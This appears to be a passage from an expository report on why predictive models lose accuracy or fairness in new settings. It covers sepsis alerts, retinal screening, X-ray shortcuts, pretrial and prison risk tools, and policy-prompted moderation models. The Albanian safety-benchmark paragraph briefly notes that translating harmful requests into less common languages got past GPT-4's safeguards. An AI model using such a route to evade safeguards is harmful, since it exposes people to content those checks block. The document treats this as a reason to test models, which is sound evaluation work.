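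Some of the variation in AUC may reflect the share of easy cases at each hospital rather than how well the model handles difficult patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a person with a sprained ankle, for example, is easy to rank below a person with sepsis. The same effect may explain part of why the AUC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where median stays were short, than at Michigan and Oregon.

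The definition of sepsis also affected the measured performance. Using the same scores for the same patients, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions they applied. Two hospitals could therefore report AUCs 0.09 apart even if their models and patients were the same.

A hospital deciding whether to switch the model on most needs to know how the new version performs before local tuning, which none of this evidence shows. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86, well within the range of the tuned copies, when calculated from the highest score in each stay, or in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it. When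 the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation that muted repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. Hospitals control this setting and no vendor's accuracy figure includes it, yet it could remove most of the model's value.

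### Who gets the false alerts

Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each of their four sites and found no large differences beyond those that went with the base rate. Tuttle and colleagues likewise describe performance as similar across racial groups. But an AUC covers all thresholds at once, and a patient experiences only the threshold in use. The rates at the threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, look much less even:

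| Patients | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 63% | 15% | 14% |
| Black | 60% | 6% | 16% |
| Under 34 | 35% | 1% | 23% |
| Over 69 | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Predictive parity nearly holds between Black and white patients, but equalized odds does not, because white patients without sepsis were more than twice as likely as Black patients without sepsis to set off an alert. If the white patients were older on average, age could account for part of that gap.

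The difference between age groups is far larger. The model falsely flagged nearly a third of older patients without sepsis, which may lead to needless tests and antibiotics. Among patients under 34, it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, arguably the worse error, although there were only 54 such cases. The overall true positive rate of 62% would badly mislead a hospital with mostly young patients. The hospital could lower the alert threshold for young patients, but it would first have to decide whether to treat people differently by age.

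### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

A model can also cause trouble in a new setting even if it stays accurate. Google built a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In earlier tests on stored images, it had performed about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses in Thailand used the system with patients. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses.

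Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and emailed the images to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. Results usually took another week or two. The new system was meant to give results immediately. Some nurses also hoped it would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

Google designed the system to reject any image too poor to grade safely. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had been able to screen only ten in the first two hours.

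Like the 0.8 threshold in the toxicity classifier, the cut-off for image quality reflects a judgment about consequences. Rejecting a blurred image in a laboratory does almost no harm and protects the accuracy figure, but in a rural clinic it can cost someone a day's pay. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This corrected much of the harm without changing the model.

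The system remained accurate in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy in 7,651 patients. It caught 91% of these cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the images, and had almost the same false positive rate. A hospital that looked only at these figures would not learn that the clinics had struggled with lighting and slow connections.

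Poor images are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge reports a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Training the assistants might help such a clinic more than a better model would.

### Shortcuts

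Fairness can fail to transfer when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label at the training site but has no reliable connection with the disease elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and that 40% of the portable images show pneumonia but only 5% of the others do. If the portable images have a recognisable look, a model can do well largely by detecting that look. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the same model will give healthy patients high scores for pneumonia. Testing at the first hospital, even on images held back from training, cannot expose the problem, because the shortcut works on those images too.

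*CheXpedition* (2020) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray models failed at new institutions because they had relied on such cues. The concern remains with newer kinds of models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines shortcuts in a model that learns from medical images and text together.

A patient's age, sex or race can also serve as a shortcut, since image models can infer all three from an X-ray. If a disease is more common among older patients at the training hospital, a model can simply raise the score of anyone whose chest looks old. Healthy older people then get more false alarms, and the illnesses of younger people go unnoticed. (The sepsis alerts near Boston show the same pattern, but age is a real risk factor for sepsis, so the pattern alone does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut.)

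Yang and colleagues tested what happens when developers remove such unfairness and then move the model. Their study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), covers radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six collections of chest X-rays from several countries. They compared error rates between patients grouped by age, race and sex, which is the comparison used in equalized odds. For a model that decides whether an X-ray is normal, the most worrying error is declaring a sick patient healthy.

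The study found that the models used demographic shortcuts, and that standard corrections could close the fairness gaps on new images from the original source with little loss of accuracy. On images from other sources, the corrected models were often no longer the fairest. The fairest models there were often those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics.

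This would be expected if a correction offsets a shortcut only at the strength the shortcut has in the training hospital. Suppose older patients there have twice the disease rate of younger ones, and the developer adjusts the model until its error rates match for the two groups. At a hospital where both groups have the same disease rate, the same adjustment may overshoot, which can't happen with a model that never relied on age. Discarding demographic information is still only a rule of thumb, and it could do harm where age or sex helps to diagnose the disease. A hospital that buys a "fair" X-ray model based on the developer's own tests therefore has weak evidence that the model will be fair to its own patients.

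The dermatology model that Schrouff and colleagues found to be less fair in Colombia supports the same conclusion. They stress that whether a correction works depends heavily on which parts of the data have changed. They tested both health records and skin images and found shifts more complicated than researchers often assume. A method that corrects only for a change in the age mix, for example, would have missed the changes in Colombia's skin conditions and images.

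### Models that transferred well

Many medical models keep their accuracy in new hospitals. *CheXpedition* found that existing chest X-ray models might work in new clinical settings without fine-tuning, but that this is not guaranteed. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a delirium prediction model that stayed accurate in live use at a second hospital without retraining, but produced so many false positives that it risked burdening the nurses.

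Comparing several models by the same developer gives a fairer picture. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's models, including the original sepsis model.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (unplanned intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
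| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, original model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model's average performance barely dropped at new hospitals. This may be partly because intensive care and death are events that every hospital records, whereas sepsis depends on a definition. But a missed appointment is just as easy to record, and the model that predicts it fared worst. Perhaps failing organs look much the same everywhere, while the reasons people miss appointments depend on local buses, jobs and clinic hours. The deterioration model's results still varied widely, from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one of seven hospitals in a single study.

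The readmission results suggest that the type of patient can matter more than the distance between hospitals. The American model had an AUC of 0.69 among general inpatients at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, close to Epic's own figure. At three hospitals in the Duke University area, its AUC among general inpatients was 0.72 to 0.76, but among 467 Duke patients receiving antibiotics after discharge it was only 0.51. An antibiotics clinic that relied on a good result for its whole hospital would therefore have overestimated the model's accuracy for its own patients.

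## Risk scores applied to other jurisdictions and peoples

The model that predicts missed appointments did worst at new hospitals among the Epic models that Patel and colleagues compared. Many American courts use similar scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and a wrong prediction can put someone in jail. Prisons use related tools to estimate whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Many of these tools are much simpler than a toxicity classifier, and some are just a short table of points, but they can mislead in a new place for many of the same reasons.

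### From past cases to a recommendation

An actuarial tool estimates one person's risk from what happened to similar people in the past, much as an insurer does. Suppose a developer collects the records of 10,000 defendants whom a court released before trial, and looks for facts that were more common among those who missed a hearing. The developer gives one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for each hearing missed in the past two years, up to four. The points add up to a score from 0 to 6. Of the defendants with no points, 10% missed a hearing, compared with 40% of those with five or six. The developer calls a score of five or six "high", and the court decides that a high score should lead to a recommendation of detention. (Even in the original data, six in ten "high-risk" defendants came to every hearing.)

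A second county adopts the tool. Its court sends text reminders, and only 25% of high scorers there miss a hearing. The tool may still rank defendants in the right order, but a "high" score now indicates a much smaller risk than the first court had in mind. A lower base rate could have the same effect even without reminders, as it did with the classifier's flags on teenagers.

The two courts may also define a failure to appear differently. If a defendant arrives at two in the afternoon for a nine o'clock hearing, one clerk might record a failure and another might find him a later slot. A defendant who has done this twice and now has a pending charge would score five points, which is high, using the first county's records, but only one point using the second's. The definition affects both the tool's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

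Policing similarly affects both risk scores and the outcomes used to test them. *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* describes how ethno-racial and economic disadvantage lead to more arrests and prosecutions, which assessors then see as a longer criminal history. Many tools also use a new arrest as the outcome they predict. If police stop one group more often for the same conduct, its members get higher scores and are recorded as reoffending more often. The tool could then appear accurate in a local test against arrest records, because the scores and the outcomes contain the same distortion.

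### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, complained in 2000 about the tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess him. The case reached the country's highest court 17 years later. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerns five tools:

- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised assesses psychopathy, although staff also use it to assess the risk of reoffending.
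- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide assess the risk of violent reoffending.
- The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender assesses the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff deliver treatment.

Ewert argued that the developers had built and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The trial judge found that staff had considered scores from some of the tools when they set Ewert's security level, decided whether to recommend parole and refused him escorted absences.

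Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought that cultural differences probably made the tools work differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but Hart gave it little weight, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help.

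Nobody had shown to the judge's satisfaction that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, or that they were invalid. The lack of proof of validity reflected the state of the research, and a tool that nobody has tested on a group may still work well for that group. Ewert could prove only that the tools had not been shown to be valid, so his case depended on whether each law required more than that.

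The corrections statute requires the Correctional Service of Canada to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal held that Ewert had to prove the tools were likely to give false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed, because the statute concerns the steps the Service took to check its information. The Service had known about the concern since 2000, and research was feasible. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. It had broken the law because it had done nothing to confirm that these five were valid. The majority found support in another part of the statute, which requires the Service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people.

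The government had argued that the duty covered only gathering and recording information. The two dissenting judges agreed that the Service just had to keep accurate records of the scores. They reasoned that "information" should mean the same thing in this subsection as in the next one, which lets prisoners correct errors in their files. On that reading, the Service could comply by recording a score accurately, even if the score was meaningless.

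All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. He argued that the Service's use of the tools was arbitrary or overbroad, and so violated his rights to liberty and security. To succeed, he had to prove that using the tools had no rational connection with the aim of predicting risk, but a tool can be less accurate for one group and still have some connection with that aim. His equality claim failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

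Ewert therefore won one claim and lost the others because the same research was missing. The majority's reading of the statute is sensible, because the Service had the records and the money to test the tools and Ewert did not. If prisoners always had to prove that a tool was invalid, the Service would have a reason not to test it.

The court's remedy was limited to a declaration that the Service had broken the statute. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's temporary ban on using his scores. To keep using the tools, the Service had to find out whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the answer, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them. The court also noted that an inaccurate tool might underestimate risk and so endanger the public.

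### The prison service since 2018

The *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) of the Office of the Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, found little progress six years after the judgment. The Service had not publicly responded to the judgment, and it had no validated tool developed by or for Indigenous people and no date for one.

*Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024), a review commissioned by the Correctional Service of Canada, covers 91 studies of 22 risk assessment tools. According to the Correctional Investigator, most of the tools met at least the minimum standard for predicting outcomes among Indigenous people, but most predicted less well for them than for others. Two of the Service's own tools were among the least accurate for Indigenous people. The weakest predictors were facts that cannot change, such as age when first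 sent to federal prison.

The Service replied that it had tested its Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff set a new prisoner's security level. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders (2024)* reports that the scale still predicts outcomes for that group. This finding is relevant to the Investigator's wider concern about security levels, but the scale is not one of Ewert's five tools. The Investigator had also asked for independent research, but the Service's own research branch did the work, with advice from outside academics.

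Work on a new tool has been slow. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Summary of CSC advancement*, a four-year project with the University of Regina ended in 2023–24, and the Service then began examining how to apply the results. In October 2025, more than 25 years after Ewert first complained, a briefing for a Senate committee appearance still described an Indigenous-informed security classification process as "ongoing work".

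Research has become more favourable to at least some tools. *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons (2025)* combines 45 studies of three widely used tools, including the Hare checklist, covering 86,409 people from several countries. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for others, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Results varied considerably between studies, and one of the three tools may predict less well for Indigenous people.

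A tool can overestimate Indigenous prisoners' risk even if its scores correlate with reoffending about as strongly for them as for other prisoners. Suppose half of each group gets a high score and half gets a low score. In the first group, 50% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffend, compared with 40% and 10% in the second group. The correlation is similar in both groups, but a parole board that applied the first group's percentages to everyone would overestimate the second group's risk by ten percentage points at each score. To detect this, researchers have to compare the reoffending rates of people in different groups who have the same score.

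### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether, before trial, the defendant will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Its developers used data from many American jurisdictions, so it should depend less on the practices of any one court than a tool built on that court's data alone.

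The PSA also leaves some decisions to each county. In San Francisco, as Skog and Lacoe (2021) explain in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, the courts, the sheriff, the district attorney and others wrote a local framework that turns the scores into a recommendation to the judge. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) reports that the county adopted the tool with a similar framework in 2016. The scoring rules come from elsewhere, but the county chooses the cut-offs at which a score leads to supervision or detention, so it does not import another court's judgment about which mistakes are worse. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same scores and different recommendations, and one county's figures on who stays in jail are a poor guide to another's.

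The PSA's accuracy varies by place even though its points stay the same. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research is an organisation that helps courts use the tool. Its *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives AUCs from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the outcome and location. The summary calls 0.55 "fair" by criminal justice standards, although random scores would give 0.5.

Kentucky's statewide study of more than 168,000 cases was more encouraging, with AUCs above 0.64 for all three outcomes. Accuracy was broadly similar across racial groups, with a modest difference in predicting missed hearings. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that researchers in Fulton County, Georgia, found no evidence that people of colour got higher scores than their outcomes justified. A correlation or an AUC does not compare scores with outcome rates in this way.

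*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 felony cases from 2017 to 2023 in the New Mexico county and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. The PSA predicted missed hearings and new arrests about equally well across racial groups, but its warning flag for violent crime performed poorly for Black defendants. Violent arrests before trial are rare, so chance may explain part of a poor result in a small group. Even so, the county would have no good evidence that the flag works for those defendants, much as the Correctional Service had none for Ewert. The county could stop showing judges the flag until it had such evidence and keep using the rest of the tool.

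Yolo County, California, uses a different pretrial tool, which came from Ohio. A local study in 2021 found that the tool predicted failures accurately and that risk levels did not differ significantly by race or gender. Similar risk levels are reassuring if the groups fail at similar rates, but they do not show that the scores are equally accurate for each group.

Local testing is practical. California requires pretrial agencies that use risk scores to test them locally, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2023). Smaller places do it too, as *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) shows.

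### An imported score or a judge's own impression

The best argument for borrowing a risk tool that has worked elsewhere is that judges may do worse without it. If a county dropped a tool with an AUC of 0.58, its judges would still have to decide whom to release, and if their own impressions would rank defendants with an AUC of 0.53, their decisions could get worse. The Canadian government argued similarly in Ewert's case that actuarial scores are objective and so reduce the bias in clinical judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that if the scores are useful because science can validate them, the Correctional Service has all the more reason to check them. Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson, in *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders of Indigenous Heritage*, also favour structured and objective assessment, but say that it needs empirical validation to justify its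 use with a diverse population.

Evidence from Canadian prisons gives some reason to doubt that human discretion would be fairer than a risk score. The Office of the Correctional Investigator cites a 2022 audit which found that staff were more likely to place Indigenous prisoners than other prisoners at a higher security level than the Custody Rating Scale recommended. Staff also moved fewer Indigenous prisoners down to minimum security. But the audit does not show whether the staff or the scale predicted better, and the staff had already seen the scores, so their decisions do not show how they would judge without them.

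A county could ask judges to record their own estimate of each defendant's risk before they see the score. It could then compare the estimates and the scores with what happens. But nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can partly estimate this from the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges, since stricter judges would have detained some of them.

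Even then, the county would know only whether the score predicts better than the judge, but in practice the judge sees the score and then decides. A more direct test is to show judges the score in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare missed hearings, new arrests and days in jail between the two halves within each racial group. If defendants whose judges saw the score spend fewer days in jail, and no more of them miss court or get arrested, the tool is helping despite its low AUC.

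Such a comparison would take longer in prisons, since someone serving a life sentence may not be released for decades. The Correctional Service could start with outcomes that appear sooner, such as serious misconduct, and compare Indigenous prisoners with other prisoners who received the same score.

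## Whether general-purpose language models avoid the trap

A toxicity classifier or a pretrial risk score is trained on one set of records to do one job. A large language model is trained on a huge and varied collection of text, and people use the same model to draft letters, answer medical questions and moderate forums. One could therefore argue that such models escape the portability trap, because their training text comes from many settings, nobody designed them for a particular one, and anyone who needs local rules can put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request.

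Each premise is partly true, which makes the argument both attractive and risky. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, predicted that models meant for every field would make the trap more tempting. Experts in a field normally help choose a model's data and notice when its output looks wrong. If a model is supposed to work everywhere, an organisation can easily decide it doesn't need to pay these experts.

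### Broad data, uneven coverage

Broad training data helps most in languages with plenty of text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives two moderation models' scores on general-knowledge exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 82% in Hindi, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The smaller model scored 82% in Spanish and 53% in Yoruba, so a bigger model narrows the gap slightly. OpenAI warns that these tests took place in a chat setting and do not directly assess moderation. Still, a model that does worse on exam questions in Yoruba will probably also misread more Yoruba insults.

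Safety tests are concentrated in a few languages too. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, found that existing multilingual tests either omit Albanian or include it only as machine translations of English prompts, which miss local kinds of harm. They published 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, but have not yet reported how any model responds to them. The prompts use only the standard written language. The researchers acknowledge that harmful slang often appears in dialect and informal speech, so their test may underestimate the risk to many Albanian speakers. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would do, but it is a reason to test them in such languages.

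Developers also deliberately remove some of the breadth of the training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that filtering training text with Perspective removes a disproportionate share of African American English and LGBTQ+ content. How much this affects today's models is unknown because developers rarely publish their training data.

### The setting that safety training supplies

A general-purpose language model has a design context even though it is not built for one setting, such as a particular court or forum. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of their responses. The raters and their instructions are part of the design context because they help decide which answers are acceptable. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ratings come from particular people, who judge particular qualities at a particular time.

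This is easier to see in models built to check other models' conversations, because their developers have published more detail. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta fine-tuned a small language model to detect unsafe requests and responses. Meta's red team, which normally tries to provoke failures in models, labelled 13,997 pairs of requests and responses using six categories of harm. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the requests, and suicide and self-harm for only 89. The owner of a platform for teenagers would probably have chosen a different balance. Google trained *ShieldGemma* (2024), which covers four kinds of harm, mainly on synthetic (model-generated) text.

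Evaluation sets also reflect assumptions about what can go wrong. OpenAI's larger moderation model scored 93% and 95% on the two parts of BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers to questions about people. Anthis and colleagues accept that such tests are informative but argue that a good score is not the same as fairness. A model could avoid every stereotype in BBQ and still flag one group's harmless posts twice as often as another's.

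### The impossibility argument

Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses. For group measures such as equalized odds, their argument runs:

1. A group measure compares rates within some population, such as the defendants in one county.
2. A general-purpose model has no identifiable target population. Its training text is not a table of people, and its users can apply it to anyone.
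3. Fairness in one population does not guarantee fairness in the next. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair on every data distribution it might meet. (A trivial model, which treats everyone identically, can.)
4. Different uses also make conflicting demands. A lender may need a model that ignores sex, while a doctor needs one that takes pregnancy into account. Removing the information for the lender would harm the patient.
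5. So no single adjustment can make the model fair for every use.

Combining models can also create unfairness, because a system can have unequal false positive rates across groups even when each model in it has equal ones. Suppose a platform removes a post only when two classifiers both flag it, and each wrongly flags 10% of adults' harmless posts and 10% of teenagers'. If the classifiers flag the same harmless posts by teenagers but mostly different ones by adults, the platform might remove 10% of teenagers' harmless posts and 2% of adults'.

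The proof about data distributions applies to a small toxicity classifier as much as to a language model. Language models differ in that the developer cannot say which population or task to test, though the deployer often can. The owner of the teenagers' platform, for example, has one task, known groups of users and a supply of posts, and can measure whether the model wrongly flags teenagers more often than adults.

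Anthis and colleagues recommend this kind of evaluation, one use at a time. They also say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that it is an open question how far real systems can partly satisfy the measures. Their argument is strong against a developer who certifies a model as fair in general, but it gives a platform no reason to think that its own test will fail. The reply works less well for a general-purpose chat assistant, because nobody can list its uses in advance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that companies share data on how people use their models, which would at least show outside researchers where to start.

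### How a model applies a written policy

The third premise, that a user can simply state the local rules, is the most promising. An ordinary classifier receives only labelled examples, never the rules behind them, so a new rule means new labels and retraining. A policy-prompted model receives the rules along with each post. In Llama Guard, an early version of the idea, the prompt has four parts:

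1. guidelines, which list numbered categories and describe what is safe and unsafe in each;
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's responses;
3. the conversation itself;
4. the required format of the answer.

The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories the conversation violates. Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A platform can therefore use the probability of "unsafe" as the first word as a score and apply a threshold to it.

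A model trained on one fixed list of categories might learn to ignore the guidelines and flag whatever was on that list. To discourage this, Inan and colleagues randomly deleted some categories that a training example did not violate. In other cases they deleted every category the example did violate and changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The model had to learn that the same conversation could be unsafe under one set of guidelines and safe under another. A deployer can supply new categories without retraining the model, using either descriptions alone or descriptions with two to four examples of each category.

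OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and some content, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a conclusion. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI trained the internal tool on which the model is based by giving it policies to apply and rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI recommends this approach where harms change quickly, where a small classifier would miss nuances, or where a platform has too few examples to train one. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post can be too slow and expensive.

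Researchers describe the adaptability of the earlier models differently. Hartmann and colleagues say that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from the prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, group both with models largely confined to the categories they were trained on. These descriptions are compatible, since a model can accept a new policy and still be little affected by it.

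### Unfamiliar rules

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can apply policies they have not seen. They used 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The third expresses a similar structure in an invented framework with its own concepts, so that a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the rules that were broken.

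| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

An exact match is a demanding standard. If errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged 96% of rules correctly would get all 16 right only about half the time. A platform with four simple rules could expect much better results than those in the first column. The answer key may also contain mistakes, because language models wrote the policies and decided the labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those labels a little over 90% of the time.

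Neither point explains the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% when gpt-oss-safeguard had to handle exceptions. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of that loss, but for this test the researchers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule, which a platform would have to do itself. With an invented framework, the model was right in only 8% of cases even with this help.

The errors resemble those of older classifiers. Models matched words in the conversation to words in a rule without accounting for who had said them or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a chatbot's report of someone else's view as the chatbot's own. In the same way, a model could flag a teenager who quotes an insult to complain about it.

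Stronger models will probably do better. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason helped only slightly with separate rules but considerably with the invented framework, and developers have since released more capable models. Small models are also improving. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a model with 4 billion parameters that detects whether an AI agent has broken rules written by the user. The model was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another, although detecting whether a policy has been broken is easier than identifying every broken rule.

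### A policy for young users

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, tested whether changing the policy is enough to make general moderation models work for young people. They collected chats with AI systems from 15 Americans aged 13 to 21, added synthetic conversations, and labelled short exchanges for risks such as grooming, manipulation and emotional dependence. They ran each adaptable model twice, first with its own categories and then with the youth categories in the prompt. The table gives the true positive rate on 2,921 exchanges, of which 1,852 were risky.

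| Model | Own categories | Youth categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | – |
| Perspective | 23% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 8% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 44% |
| Aegis | 45% | 66% |
| YouthSafe (fine-tuned on youth chats) | – | 89% |

The new categories helped Aegis a great deal and Llama Guard 3 hardly at all. Llama Guard's low true positive rate may be partly due to its threshold, because it ranked risky exchanges above safe ones much better than that rate suggests. A lower threshold would catch more risky exchanges but also raise more false alarms. These models are no longer new, but the comparison shows why a deployer should not assume that a model will follow a policy just because it takes one as input.

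Fine-tuning worked best, but the test favoured it. YouthSafe's training and test data came from the same 15 people and the same method of generating conversations, so the result does not show how well it would work with other young people. Its 88% precision also depends on the high share of risky exchanges in the test, which was 63%. The counts imply a false positive rate of about 21%. In the real chats that Yu and colleagues collected, only 23% of exchanges were risky. If both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 56%, and nearly half the alerts would be false.

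The study also does not settle the question for the teenagers' platform, because it covers conversations with AI systems. A bot encouraging dependence is a different problem from classmates insulting each other.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, written as prompts, that a platform can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods, but have no separate category for bullying. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. A platform that used them unchanged could still fall into the portability trap, because the policies, like a trained model, reflect someone else's idea of which risks matter.

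### The same game in a different story

Deployers also need to know whether test results remain valid when they describe the task differently. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, studied this with seven tasks from experimental economics. For each task they wrote 40 versions that told different stories but kept the same choices and payoffs. A player might be "Employee 47" in one version and "Player A" in another. The experiment had three steps:

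1. They varied the sums of money and recorded a model's choices many times in each version.
2. They fitted a simple formula, a linear regression, that predicted the choices from the sums alone, using data from several versions.
3. They tested the formula on a version left out of the fitting, and compared it with a formula fitted to that version's own data.

If the story made no difference, the two formulas should give nearly the same predictions. To measure the difference, Dong and colleagues paired each formula's predictions with the model's actual choices, which gives two probability distributions, P and Q. The portability loss is the total variation distance between them:

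TV(P, Q) = the largest value of | P(E) − Q(E) | over all events E

A loss of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a loss of 1 means they do not overlap. If someone evaluates the predictions and choices with any score between 0 and 1, the average scores under the two formulas differ by at most the loss.

| Task | What the model decides | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
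| Beauty contest | A number, given what others may guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-by-two games | A move, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money if the other player can refuse | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How much to give a player who has no say | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to entrust to a partner | 0.525 |

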